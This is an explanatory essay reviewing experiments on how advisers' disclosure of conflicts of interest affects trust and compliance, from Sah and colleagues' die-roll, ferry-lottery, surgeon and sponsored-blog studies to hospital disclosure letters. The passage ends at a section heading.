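Participants' answers about helping are the researchers' main evidence that insinuation anxiety is separate from the panhandler effect, the pressure to do the adviser a favor. In Experiment 2, participants who heard a disclosure were less inclined to help the doctor by following his advice than those who heard none. In Experiment 3, disclosure made no difference to this inclination, even though the doctor had all but asked for a favor. Disclosure increased insinuation anxiety in both experiments. If the two pressures were the same, or if participants had felt both, their inclination to help should have risen along with their anxiety.

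Sah, Loewenstein and Cain suggest that the fall in Experiment 2 reflects patients' surprise at the idea that they might be there to help the doctor. That is plausible, but as in the die-roll surveys, the question doesn't separate wanting to help from feeling obliged to. A patient irritated by the disclosure might say he had no wish to help the doctor and still find it hard to turn the doctor down in person.

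In the die-roll experiments, people gave higher ratings on a similar question after a disclosure, so this kind of question can capture some of the pressure. But those people had just faced a real adviser, while the patients were imagining one. The researchers argue that people underestimate social pressure when they imagine a situation. If so, the pressure to do the doctor a favor could also be stronger in a real consultation than the patients' answers suggest.

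### The lottery on the ferry

Experiment 4 moved to a face-to-face setting, a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. The participants were 253 passengers with an average age of about 45. A middle-aged white man in business-casual clothes offered each of them $5 to fill out a one-page survey about the ferry. Afterward, he told them they could take the $5 in cash or enter a "mystery cash lottery" that paid between $0 and $10. The passengers didn't know that the lottery's average payout was $4.72.

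The man was working for the researchers, who had trained him to follow a script. Some passengers got no advice. He recommended the lottery to the others, saying that he had seen many of the payouts and that it often paid nicely. He told some of these passengers nothing more. He told others beforehand that he would get a small bonus if they picked the lottery, and the researchers did pay him 50 cents each time. He told the rest of those he advised that the lottery involved some risk. This warning tested whether any extra remark made people comply more, simply because the conversation lasted longer.

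| Share who chose the lottery | No advice | Advice only | Advice and a warning about risk | Advice and disclosure of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 8% (5 of 61) | 20% (14 of 70) | 17% (10 of 60) | 42% (26 of 62) |
| Women | 6% (2 of 36) | 15% (6 of 41) | 22% (7 of 32) | 47% (18 of 38) |
| Men | 12% (3 of 25) | 32% (8 of 25) | 12% (3 of 26) | 29% (6 of 21) |

After the man disclosed his bonus, 42 percent of passengers chose the lottery, about twice as many as when he gave the advice alone. The difference is statistically significant (p = .006), and so are the differences from the other two groups. The three groups that heard no disclosure didn't differ significantly from one another (p = .16), so the effect of the advice itself is much less certain. The warning about risk didn't raise compliance, so the extra conversation can't explain the result.

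After choosing, the passengers answered questions on a seven-point scale and sealed their answers in an envelope for the researchers. Those who had heard about the bonus trusted the man less than those who got his advice without hearing about it (4.75 against 5.19, p = .048). They also reported more insinuation anxiety (2.89 against 2.59), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .072).

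Even that modest difference is hard to interpret, because the anxiety score averaged two statements. The first was about concern that the man would think the passenger suspected him of bias, which is how the researchers define insinuation anxiety. The second was about feeling uncomfortable because of a suspicion that the recommendation was biased. Someone who had just heard about a bonus could easily agree with the second statement without worrying about what the man thought of him. People gave very similar answers to both statements, so we can't tell from the combined score how much of the difference was worry about refusing and how much was ordinary suspicion.

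The passengers also answered after choosing, as the die-roll recipients had, so the average may not reflect how anxious they were when they chose.

### Why did women and men respond differently?

Disclosure affected women and men differently, which the overall figures don't show and the researchers hadn't predicted. Among women, 15 percent chose the lottery when the man gave only advice and 47 percent did so when he disclosed his bonus. Among men, the figures were 32 and 29 percent. Compared with the other two groups that received advice, taken together, disclosure also lowered women's trust from 5.30 to 4.55 and raised their insinuation anxiety from 2.42 to 2.97. Men's answers on both measures moved slightly in the opposite direction, but these changes could easily be due to chance.

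The difference between the sexes was itself statistically significant for trust (p = .045) and for insinuation anxiety (p = .03). That is better evidence than a significant effect in one group and none in the other, which can happen just because one group is smaller. Still, the researchers found this difference while looking through data they had collected for another purpose, and they had seen no such difference in the three scenario experiments. Only 21 of the passengers who heard the disclosure were men, too few to rule out a moderate effect on them.

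Sah, Loewenstein and Cain offer several possible reasons. Women may have been more likely to expect the man to put their interests first, so his disclosure changed more for them. The men may have thought of him as a salesman from the start, so turning down his suggestion implied nothing new. When he hadn't disclosed his bonus, the men reported lower trust than the women (5.00 against 5.30), which fits this explanation, though the difference is small. Or the women may have thought he had more authority or power than they did, or felt that he expected more cooperation from them.

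The same man approached every passenger, so the experiment can't show whether women are more prone to insinuation anxiety in general or only more reluctant to refuse a man of his age and appearance. A similar experiment with advisers of both sexes would help answer this. The researchers suggest that disclosure may do the most harm to people with less authority, power or status, but they measured none of these, so this is a guess based on the difference between women and men.

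### Is it harder to refuse in person than in imagination?

Disclosure increased compliance only on the ferry. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain think this is because people imagining a visit to the doctor underestimate how uncomfortable it would be to turn him down. For support, they cite *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2012), which tested how well people predict their own behavior in embarrassing situations.

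In one of those experiments, 61 students could earn $2 by telling the class a funny story five days later. Ten of the 30 students in the control group (33 percent) said they would do it. When the researchers asked again on the day, only 4 (13 percent) were still willing, and no one who had first declined had changed their mind.

The other 31 students watched a frightening clip from *The Shining* before making their predictions. Only 2 of them said they would tell a story, and none did. The clip had nothing to do with public speaking, but Van Boven and colleagues think that the fright reminded these students how anxiety feels, and that the calm students in the control group underestimated how it would affect them. They call this failure to anticipate an emotion's influence an empathy gap.

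A person listening to a recorded doctor is also calm. He can judge fairly well what he might lose by following bad advice, because the loss doesn't depend on anyone being in the room, but he may underestimate how awkward refusing would be. Under the compliance rule, he would then predict refusing advice he would actually accept. This could explain why people in the scenario experiments reported more anxiety without being more willing to comply.

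*For a Dollar, Would You…?* describes a robust tendency for people to underestimate how likely others are to comply with their requests, though the tendency weakens when they offer money in exchange. If advisers make the same mistake, a doctor could mention his fee in good faith without realizing how much harder he has made it for a patient to refuse. In the first die-roll experiment, though, advisers who disclosed their stake sensed that their recipients were less comfortable refusing.

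However, refusing a doctor's advice differs from telling a story in front of a class, and none of these experiments compared imagined and real refusals of the same advice. The ferry experiment also differed from the imagined consultations in many other ways. The adviser was an interviewer rather than a doctor, the disclosure concerned a small bonus, and the passengers chose once between two payments instead of rating how likely they were to do something.

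The most important difference may be what people stood to lose. The patients were deciding about surgery or an experimental treatment. A passenger who chose the lottery gave up only 28 cents on average. He knew only that it paid between $0 and $10, so he might reasonably have guessed that it was worth about as much as the cash. Even slight discomfort could outweigh such a small expected loss. Under the compliance rule, disclosure should therefore increase compliance more easily on the ferry than in the doctor's office, even if people could imagine their own discomfort perfectly.

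The researchers had also predicted that insinuation anxiety would be stronger on the ferry than in the scenarios, but the scores don't show this. The average after disclosure was 2.89 on a seven-point scale, which is lower, relative to the length of the scale, than in any of the three scenario experiments. The increase was also smaller, at a little under 0.3 standard deviations compared with about 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison is rough because the questions differed somewhat, but disclosure had the weakest effect on reported anxiety in the ferry experiment, the only one in which it increased compliance.

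Van Boven and colleagues offer a possible answer, arguing that people can imagine embarrassment and even feel some of it, but that it affects their decisions less than it would in the actual situation. They add that emotions often influence people without their noticing. If so, passengers could have reported no more anxiety than the people who imagined being patients and still have acted on it more. Researchers could test this by offering everyone the same choice with the same disclosure, and having half of the participants imagine it while the others face a real adviser.

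### Which pressure were the passengers responding to?

Even if social pressure explains what happened on the ferry, the experiment doesn't show that the pressure was insinuation anxiety. The passengers also rated whether they had felt pressure to help the interviewer, which is a better measure of the panhandler effect than whether they wanted to help. Overall, disclosure raised this rating only from 2.61 to 2.85, which could be due to chance (p = .18). But among women, the group whose behavior changed, it rose from 2.47 to 2.97, almost as much as their insinuation anxiety did. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain acknowledge that the ferry was closer to a sales setting than the imagined consultations and that passengers may have felt both pressures.

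Some passengers may also have taken the lottery out of generosity rather than pressure, since they gave up almost nothing by taking it and it earned the man a bonus. Passengers were asked a general question about how uncomfortable it was, or would have been, to turn down the recommendation. That question should have picked up either kind of pressure, but the answers didn't differ significantly with and without disclosure (p = .13). The experiment had no condition in which passengers knew about the bonus but could choose without the man seeing, which would have helped to separate generosity from pressure.

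The man's delivery may also have affected the result. He followed a script, but he necessarily knew which version he was giving, and he earned his 50 cents whenever a passenger chose the lottery. If he sounded warmer or more apologetic when he mentioned the bonus, his manner may have caused some of the increase. Using several interviewers, ideally unaware of what the researchers expected, would have reduced this concern.

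The evidence that people feel insinuation anxiety is therefore stronger than the evidence that they act on it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe their article as an "existence proof" and leave open how much the anxiety affects whether people follow advice they distrust. Their best evidence of an effect comes from Experiment 2, in which some participants learned about the doctor's payments only from a clinic notice. These participants trusted the doctor about as little as those he told himself, but they tended to worry less about offending him and were less willing to follow his advice.

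## When does admitting a bias make an adviser more trusted?

In the experiments with lotteries and referral fees, people trusted an adviser less once they learned what she stood to gain. But some admissions increase trust. When a surgeon says he is biased toward surgery, a patient may think more highly of him as a surgeon and be more likely to choose an operation. The patient then follows the advice because he trusts it, and may feel no pressure to do so.

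The kind of trust that has risen matters. Sah and Feiler separate an adviser's competence, which determines whether she can give good advice, from her character, which covers honesty and good intentions and determines whether she will. The trust ratings in the die-roll experiments were about good intentions, and a surgeon who admits a bias could easily be rated lower on those but higher on expertise.

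### Surgeons who admit that they prefer surgery

Prostate cancer that hasn't spread usually grows slowly, so men have time to decide what to do. Surgery and radiation have similar five-year rates of death and complications, but specialists tend to prefer the treatment they provide. When researchers asked them what they would choose for themselves, 79 percent of male surgeons said surgery and 92 percent of radiation oncologists said radiation. Patients usually get the diagnosis from the surgeon who did the biopsy.

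Some surgeons warn their patients that they are biased, for example by saying "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased toward surgery." Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied recorded consultations at four US Veterans Affairs hospitals in which men learned that they had the disease. The study used 219 transcripts, according to *Disclosing specialty bias may facilitate more patient trust* in Becker's ASC Review. Six months later, 71 percent of the men whose surgeon had admitted a bias had chosen surgery, compared with 26 percent of the others.

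This comparison can't show that the admission changed anyone's mind. The two groups hadn't differed significantly in their preference for surgery in a survey before the consultation, so it is unlikely that one group had wanted surgery more from the start. But the surgeons chose when to mention their bias, and they may have done so more often with men who were good candidates for surgery or who had begun to lean toward it during the conversation.

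Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel found that the surgeons also recommended surgery more strongly when they admitted a bias, so either the admission or the stronger recommendation could have swayed the men they advised. Sah suggests that the surgeons may have pressed harder because they feared that patients would otherwise discount their advice. If so, admitting a bias could have led to more operations by changing what surgeons said, even if it didn't affect patients' trust. The surgeons needn't have been trying to manipulate anyone. Fagerlin says in University of Utah Health's *when doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) that she believes they were earnestly trying to help patients make informed decisions.

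To test the admission separately, the researchers showed video clips of an actor playing a surgeon to about 450 men, who were similar to the patients in age and race. The men imagined being patients while the surgeon told them they had localized prostate cancer and discussed both treatments. Some of the men, chosen at random, also saw a clip in which the surgeon admitted his bias. Of these, 74 percent chose surgery, compared with 65 percent of the others.

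This is much better evidence that the admission itself made a difference, but the gap was only 9 points, compared with 45 in the hospitals. If the two groups were about the same size, a 9-point gap is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Much of the hospital gap therefore probably had other causes, such as the stronger recommendations. Men may also react less to an actor than to their own surgeon.

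Men who saw the admission rated the surgeon's expertise more highly. In the mediation analysis, this rating, rather than pressure to comply, accounted for the link between the admission and the choice of surgery. A disclosure that leads people to follow advice by raising their opinion of the adviser's expertise is called an expertise cue.

However, the surgeon's words came from a real consultation and included the line "Remember, I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation." This admits a bias but also claims expertise, and the men may have responded only to the claim of expertise. Testing a version in which he admitted the bias without mentioning what he knew would help to separate the two. His remark also implies that he knows less about radiation, which is a good reason to talk to a radiation oncologist before deciding.

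### A blogger who says that a company paid her

Sponsored blog posts avoid this problem, because a blogger who discloses a payment isn't claiming to know anything. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports five experiments and a field study on blogs. Several of the experiments used a post called "10 ways to make a small space seem BIG," in which Carly, a popular blogger and recent college graduate living in New York, wrote favorably about a rental website called Apartment Guide. Some of the readers, who were 18 to 24 years old, also saw a sentence in larger bold type saying that Apartment Guide sponsored the post and had paid her to review its website.

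Readers who saw this sentence were more inclined to share the post, click on the link to Apartment Guide and take Carly's advice. They also trusted her more, particularly her expertise, and thought better of the sponsor. As with the surgeon, the higher opinion of her expertise statistically explained her greater influence. Insinuation anxiety is an unlikely explanation, since Carly would never know who had ignored her post.

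It isn't clear why a payment would make someone look like an expert. Readers may assume that companies pay only the bloggers worth listening to, and so treat sponsorship as an endorsement. Disclosures were also rare at the time. The researchers found them in only 346 of more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs, so readers might have taken a disclosure as a sign that the blogger was a professional.

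The researchers think readers drew this conclusion automatically, without considering how the payment might have affected the review. Fewer than half of the readers who saw the disclosure could recall it. In another experiment, the researchers asked some readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. These readers found the post less persuasive than readers who saw the disclosure but didn't write about it. They were also the only group who thought Carly was more biased than readers who saw no disclosure did. Thinking about the payment tended to remove the advantage Carly gained from disclosing it, but these readers often still found the post at least as persuasive as readers who saw no disclosure did.

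The writing exercise is better evidence for this explanation than the poor recall, because it directly changed how much attention people paid. People can think about a sentence and still forget it a few minutes later, and anyone who missed the disclosure entirely can't have been swayed by it. But the exercise also gave readers a hint that the researchers considered the disclosure important, which may have made them more suspicious than careful reading alone would have.

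### Advisers with nothing to disclose

Advisers can also gain trust by saying they have no conflict of interest. In the *Insinuation Anxiety* experiment with the doctor who needed participants for his research, some people heard a version in which he said he had nothing to gain from the patient entering the trial. On average, they trusted him more than people who heard nothing about his interests (3.86 compared with 3.63) and felt less insinuation anxiety (1.71 compared with 1.98).

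To measure trust, the researchers asked patients whether the doctor had their best interests at heart, whether they trusted his recommendation and whether they would keep seeing him. The rise therefore reflects trust in the doctor's intentions more than trust in his expertise. The researchers suggest that some patients were worried about bias before the doctor mentioned it, since otherwise they would have needed little reassurance.

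Patients' stated likelihood of joining the trial hardly changed, at 3.07 compared with 3.01. As with the referral fee, the changes in trust and anxiety may have offset each other.

A doctor who was secretly taking a fee could also claim to have no conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) studied declarations that were true. They mainly asked whether advisers would give up a conflict so that they could say they had none. Each adviser knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. The recipient could see only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10.

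In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the recipient overestimated the number of dots, and none could avoid this conflict. Disclosing it lowered recipients' trust in the advice from 3.48 to 2.98. It also led advisers to exaggerate more, by 92 dots on average when they had to disclose and by 29 when they didn't.

In the other two experiments, advisers chose between earning $5 if the recipient was accurate and $10 if the recipient guessed at least 100 dots too high. The table shows how many chose the conflicted $10 payment.

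| | Recipient doesn't learn the choice | Adviser must disclose | Adviser may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (101 pairs) | 63% | 33% | not tested |
| Experiment 3 (248 pairs) | 39% | 16% | 23% |

When disclosure was voluntary, all 65 advisers who turned down the conflict disclosed that they had done so. Most said they wanted to show the recipient that they were trustworthy. Of the 20 advisers who accepted the conflict, 11 disclosed it, usually because they thought the recipient had a right to know.

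In Experiment 3, recipients who learned that their adviser had turned down the conflict rated their trust in the advice at 3.91 on average, whether or not the adviser had been free to keep quiet. Those who learned that the adviser had accepted the conflict rated it between 2.8 and 2.9. Recipients who learned nothing trusted advice from advisers who had turned the conflict down (3.51) about as much as advice from those who had accepted it (3.34), although the conflicted advisers' figures were on average 144 dots too high. Recipients evidently couldn't recognize bad advice on their own, so the declaration was useful information.

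Recipients also benefited from the disclosure rules. About half made accurate estimates when advisers had to disclose the payment or could choose to, compared with 30 percent when it stayed secret.

Ratings of the advisers' honesty were less consistent. In Experiment 2, advisers who said they had turned down the conflict were rated 3.77, compared with an average of about 3.2 for advisers whose payment stayed secret. In Experiment 3, advisers who declared no conflict were rated almost the same as those who said nothing, and ratings differed mainly because recipients marked down advisers who had accepted the conflict. Recipients who hear that an adviser has no reason to mislead them may find the advice more reliable without thinking the adviser more honest.

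### Good advice that counts against the adviser

If people cared only about the quality of advice, a conflict of interest wouldn't bother them when they could see that the advice was good. Sah and Feiler tested this in an online version of the die-roll game. Clients chose between two sets of prizes, worth an average of $17 (portfolio A) and $13 (portfolio B). They received advice in writing, which reduced the pressure to comply.

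In the first experiment, with 374 people, the adviser recommended A, the better portfolio. Some clients also read that she would get a $10 bonus if they chose it, so her interests matched theirs. Of the clients who read this disclosure, 33 percent wanted a different adviser for the next decision, compared with 14 percent of those who didn't. Sah and Feiler call this the disclosure penalty. It appeared even among clients who knew every possible outcome and could check that A was better. Of those clients, 13 percent chose the worse portfolio after the disclosure, compared with 4 percent without it.

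The table shows the four experiments that asked clients about changing advisers. In each cell, the first figure is for clients who received no disclosure and the second is for those who received one. The character rating is on a seven-point scale and covers honesty and good intentions.

| | Wanted to change advisers | Character rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: recommended A, bonus for A | 14% → 33% | 4.96 → 4.54 |
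| Exp. 3: the same, with disclosure worded as voluntary | 27% → 50% | 4.53 → 3.89 |
| Exp. 4: recommended B, bonus for B | 32% → 56% | 4.62 → 4.14 |
| Exp. 4: recommended A, bonus for B | 19% → 20% | 4.88 → 5.02 |
| Exp. 5: recommended A, bonus for B | 14% → 18% | 4.97 → 5.14 |
| Exp. 5: the same, and clients knew the adviser hadn't chosen the bonus | 14% → 7% | 4.97 → 5.47 |

Sah and Feiler think clients ask themselves what kind of person ends up with a conflict of interest. People tend to attribute what others do to their character and overlook the circumstances, so clients may blame the adviser for a bonus that her employer imposed on her.

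But clients could also want a new adviser out of ordinary caution. Next time, the bonus might be for the worse portfolio, and they can't be sure she would still recommend the better one. The results of Experiment 2 are harder to explain this way. In it, 164 students learned that their adviser had already decided how to share $10 with them, and then stated the smallest guaranteed sum they would accept in place of their share. On average, they would accept $3.13 after a disclosure, compared with $3.69 without one. So after a disclosure, they expected her to be less generous with money that had nothing to do with her bonus, even though she had just given them good advice.

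Some evidence from outside the laboratory also points to a loss of trust. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* examined trust after a national program, Open Payments, made drug and device companies' payments to doctors public. It used Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws, as a comparison. Relative to those states, trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points elsewhere, from an average of 15.3. The change was small, and the comparison group had only 144 people.

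### When the adviser gives something up

Disclosure can also reveal that an adviser has recommended something against her own interest. In Experiments 4 and 5, some advisers recommended portfolio A even though only recommending B would have earned them a bonus. Clients couldn't have known about this sacrifice without the disclosure. Sah and Feiler call its effect on trust the altruistic signal.

But disclosing the sacrifice on its own made no significant difference. Sah and Feiler think clients gave the adviser credit for her advice but held the conflict against her, and that the two reactions canceled out. To test this, they told some clients in Experiment 5 that the researchers had assigned the bonus and that the adviser had no say in it. Clients who read this rated her character significantly higher than clients who received no disclosure. Fewer of them wanted to change advisers, although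 that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

A final experiment used a real case from an American emergency room. The 212 participants imagined being the parent of a 14-year-old girl who had been in a minor car accident. In the scenario, the parent asked for a scan of her neck, and the doctor advised against it because of the radiation. In one version he added that his hospital, like most, was fee-for-service, so he would be paid for each scan. Participants who read this rated his character at 5.69, compared with 5.29 for those who didn't, and were more willing to listen to him in future.

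In both experiments, the adviser gave up money and also had an outside reason for the conflict. Sah and Feiler didn't test whether the same explanation would protect an adviser who recommends the option that pays her, as the financial adviser with a commission does. The explanation also has to be about why the conflict exists. In the *Insinuation Anxiety* experiment on legally required disclosure, telling participants about the law made no detectable difference to their trust in the imagined doctor, perhaps because the law explained why he mentioned his payments but not why he received them.

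An adviser could use a visible sacrifice to win trust and then exploit that trust. Sah and Feiler give the example of a waiter who points a customer to a cheaper appetizer or wine and then recommends more expensive main courses. They think advisers are unlikely to gain much by giving bad advice just to look selfless, because they still lose some trust when they disclose a conflict.

### Which admissions raise trust?

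Whether admitting a bias increases trust seems to depend on the source of the bias. A surgeon is biased toward surgery partly because of his training, which also makes him knowledgeable, and few patients would think worse of him for it. A referral fee, by contrast, is no evidence of a doctor's skill, and he could have turned it down.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Carly's readers thought more of her expertise after learning about a payment. How much attention people give the disclosure probably matters too. Her readers had a post full of decorating tips to look at, and the men in the video experiment had two cancer treatments to compare. In the portfolio game, by contrast, there was little to distract clients from a one-sentence disclosure about a bonus. Sah and Feiler suggest that people in richer settings may react to a disclosure without deliberating.

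When people do think about the adviser's motives, their trust seems to depend on what she recommended and whether she chose the conflict. They trust her more if she has turned the conflict down, or if she recommends against her own interest and they know she didn't choose the conflict. They trust her less if she recommends the option that pays her, even when they can see it is the better one.

These conclusions rest partly on comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways. The surgeon and the doctor with the referral fee discussed different illnesses with different groups of people, and the surgeon's bias came from his profession, while the doctor's conflict was financial. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by having the same doctor recommend the same treatment and disclose either a bias from his training or a referral fee, while varying how much other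 information patients received.

The results suggest that when a financial adviser earns a commission on the fund she recommends, her client's trust depends on how he learns about the commission. If she states it plainly just before he decides, he will probably trust her less. If she mentions it in one line of a long and interesting presentation about the fund, he may barely notice it, or even take it as a sign that she knows the business.

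## Which remedies reduced the pressure to comply, and by how much?

An investment firm might make it easier for a client to refuse advice by having someone else disclose the adviser's commission, or by letting the client decide after the adviser has left. Sah and colleagues tested both remedies in the die-roll game, in which a conflicted adviser gains only if the recipient takes lottery B, the worse one. The remedies lowered compliance after a disclosure by 20 to 45 percentage points.

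The table covers recipients whose adviser recommended B. The counts follow from the percentages and group sizes in the paper.

| | How the recipient learned of the conflict | How he chose | Took B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 3 | From the adviser | In front of her | 84% (26 of 31) |
| Exp. 3 | From a note | In front of her | 52% (15 of 29) |
| Exp. 4 | From the adviser | In front of her | 92% (24 of 26) |
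| Exp. 4 | From a note the adviser knew about | In front of her | 72% (26 of 36) |
| Exp. 4 | From a note the adviser didn't know about | In front of her | 47% (16 of 34) |
| Exp. 5 | From the adviser | In front of her | 88% (21 of 24) |
| Exp. 5 | The same recipients | After a chance to revise alone | 50% (12 of 24) |
| Exp. 5 | From the adviser | Alone | 59% (13 of 22) |
| Exp. 5 | No disclosure | In front of her, then a chance to revise alone | 28% both times (7 of 25) |
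| Exp. 5 | No disclosure | Alone | 15% (4 of 26) |

### A note instead of the adviser's own words

Experiment 3 used 72 pairs of strangers in a residential part of Pittsburgh. Every adviser had a conflict of interest, and every recipient learned about it. In half of the pairs, the adviser wrote the disclosure on the advice form, as in the earlier experiments (personal disclosure). In the other half, the disclosure came from a third party (external disclosure). Just before meeting the adviser, the recipient read a note on the back of his instructions. It said that the adviser would win a die roll only if the recipient chose B, and it asked him not to mention that he knew.

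Among recipients advised to take B, 84 percent took it when the adviser disclosed her stake herself, compared with 52 percent when they learned of it from the note (p = .007). Trust was similar in the two groups (2.97 and 2.76 on the five-point scale), but recipients felt more pressure after a personal disclosure. They agreed more that they wanted to help the adviser (3.77 against 3.07) and that refusing was or would have been uncomfortable (3.32 against 2.48). Sah and colleagues had predicted this pattern. It is evidence against generosity as the whole explanation for compliance, because both groups knew what the adviser stood to win.

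Recipients may have taken a note headed "Private information" as a hint from the researchers to be wary. Sah and colleagues reply that recipients in the two groups rated their advisers about equally trustworthy and honest. That makes heightened suspicion less likely, though people can guess what a researcher hopes they will do without changing their opinion of the adviser.

### What the adviser knows about the client

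The note in Experiment 3 left recipients unsure whether the adviser knew about it. In Experiment 4, with 126 pairs, the researchers wrote two versions of the note. One told recipients that their adviser knew they had this information. This made the conflict common knowledge, meaning that each side knew that the other knew. The other version told recipients that their adviser did not know they had it. A third group received a personal disclosure.

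Compliance was 92 percent after a personal disclosure, 72 percent after the note the adviser knew about, and 47 percent after the note she didn't know about. Both drops were statistically significant (p = .048 and p = .03), but the groups were small. The observed difference between the two notes was 25 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 47 points.

Sah and colleagues attribute the result to the panhandler effect, because an adviser who thinks the recipient doesn't know about her stake won't see a refusal as unwillingness to help her. But she also won't see it as distrust over that stake, so insinuation anxiety predicts the same result. Removing common knowledge therefore can't show which pressure was at work.

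Compliance was another 20 points higher when the adviser disclosed the conflict herself, even though she knew in both cases that the recipient had been told. Writing out one's stake and handing it over may feel more like asking for something. The wording also differed, since only the personal disclosure included a statement that it was in the adviser's interest for the recipient to choose B.

Common knowledge apparently changed what recipients chose but not how they said they felt. Whichever note they read, they reported almost the same wish to help (3.33 if the adviser knew about the note, 3.18 if she didn't) and almost the same discomfort at refusing (2.83 and 2.74). The two survey questions may be too crude to detect a difference in feelings, or chance may have exaggerated the difference in choices. The drop from 92 to 47 percent, which combines both steps, is better supported.

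That larger drop would be hard to reproduce outside an experiment. If a regulator made investment firms send clients a notice about commissions, every adviser would know about the rule. The nearest equivalent is the note the adviser knew about, after which almost three quarters of recipients still took the worse lottery. However, a real adviser couldn't be sure that a particular client had read the notice, so the client might find it easier to reject the advice without seeming to distrust the adviser.

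Neither experiment included a group that received no disclosure, so they can't show whether a note protects people better than silence would. The 52 and 47 percent are close to the 53 percent who followed the advice without a disclosure in Experiment 1, but the rates aren't directly comparable. The researchers had moved the Coke from lottery B to lottery A for Experiment 3, which made B less attractive. Compliance without disclosure also varied widely between experiments. When recipients chose in front of the adviser, it ranged from 28 to 64 percent across the four experiments that measured it. If it would have been about 50 percent here, the secret note only undid the harm of a personal disclosure, and the note the adviser knew about left recipients worse off than no disclosure would have.

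### A sheet of paper from the receptionist

Only the imagined consultations directly tested a remedy for insinuation anxiety. In these, a recorded doctor recommended either an early colonoscopy or surgery at a center he part-owned. Some participants heard the doctor mention his payments, either voluntarily or because the law required it. Another group read that the receptionist had handed them a disclosure from the clinic's director before they went in. In the colonoscopy scenario, the director wrote that every doctor at the clinic received a payment for each colonoscopy. In the surgery scenario, the director named the patient's doctor among those with a share in the surgery center.

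| | No disclosure | Sheet from the clinic | Doctor, voluntarily | Doctor, required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insinuation anxiety | 2.28 | 2.54 | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| Trust | 3.91 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Likely to follow the advice | 3.73 | 2.89 | 3.14 | 3.25 |

The sheet raised anxiety a little over half as much as the doctor's own disclosure did. Anxiety was significantly lower with the sheet than with the required disclosure (p = .03), but not significantly lower than with the voluntary one (p = .09), so the evidence that the sheet relieves anxiety is suggestive at best. Anxiety was still significantly higher with the sheet than with no disclosure (p = .03).

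The sheet also changed the content of the disclosure as well as its source. In the colonoscopy version, the doctor spoke of his own payment, whereas the director described an arrangement that covered every doctor at the clinic. A patient who refuses after reading the sheet may feel he is objecting to how the clinic pays its staff, which is much less personal than accusing his own doctor.

This experiment included a group that received no disclosure. People who read the sheet said they were less likely to follow the advice than that group or people who heard about the payments from the doctor, though no participant had to refuse a real doctor. A regulator would presumably want this result for the early colonoscopy, which went against the guidelines.

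### Letters from a hospital

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) tested external disclosure with real patients in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*. Their field experiment covered 1,903 people who had appointments in 2015 and 2016 with doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, a large academic hospital in Ohio. Each doctor had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients received an ordinary appointment reminder, and others received one that also disclosed the doctor's financial ties. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests*, a copy of the study's registration, lists four versions of the disclosure, which described the risks of such ties, the benefits, both or neither.

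The letters didn't lead patients to miss or cancel more appointments. After their visits, 867 patients (68 percent) completed a survey. Those who had received a disclosure knew significantly more about their doctor's financial relationships, but their trust in the doctor and the hospital did not differ significantly. Describing the risks made no difference either.

A small sample only partly explains the lack of an effect on trust. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to include enough patients to give the study an 82 percent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between any two groups, or about 0.4 standard deviations. In the imagined consultations, the receptionist's sheet lowered trust by about 0.76 standard deviations. The hospital study would probably have detected an effect of that size, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

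The patients had relationships, or at least appointments, with these doctors and may not have wanted a reason to doubt them. External disclosure is supposed to remove the social pressure and keep the warning, but these patients took in the information without becoming more wary, as far as the survey could tell. Rose and colleagues conclude that mailed disclosures work as education but are not a complete solution if patients are meant to allow for bias in their decisions. The study measured attendance, knowledge and trust, so it can't show whether the letters made it easier to turn down a doctor's advice.

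Disclosing a conflict of interest by letter may even raise some patients' trust. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, describes American research in which patients' trust didn't change overall after a mailed disclosure. But three months later, about a fifth of those who remembered the letter said they trusted their doctor more. The British study questions whether that is a good outcome, because these patients may be placing more trust in advice that could be biased.

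Being unsure whether a doctor has a conflict of interest may damage trust more than knowing. *Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice* (Derwin, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which describes the Cleveland Clinic's experience, reports that patients in the letter experiment who were unsure trusted their doctor less. However, the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to be unsure, and patients who were already suspicious may have been more likely to say they were.

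National disclosure shows a similar pattern. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* found that after companies' payments became public, Americans reported lower trust in their own doctors, whether or not they knew of any payments to them. Some of those doctors may have received nothing. Yet according to research that Derwin and colleagues cite, the public database has had little or no effect on what patients know about their own doctors' conflicts. Such publicity can make people uneasy about doctors in general without helping them judge their own doctor, which is at least the purpose of a letter about a named doctor.

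Under a Cleveland Clinic policy in force since 2013, a committee rates each large financial conflict by how much the clinician earns and how risky the treatment is. The mildest conflicts require only a notice on the hospital's website. For those in the middle, the clinician must tell the patient orally or in writing. For the most serious, such as when a surgeon earns $100,000 a year or more from the maker of a product he uses in invasive operations, the patient must be told orally and the consent form must record the conflict. The committee put 22 of 157 conflicts in this last group between January 2016 and January 2021.

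The die-roll results suggest that patients in those 22 cases would feel the most pressure to comply when a bad decision could hurt them most. But an oral disclosure is much harder to miss than a web page. The hospital could reduce the pressure by having a nurse or an administrator explain the conflict to the patient before the surgeon comes in.

### Deciding after the adviser has left

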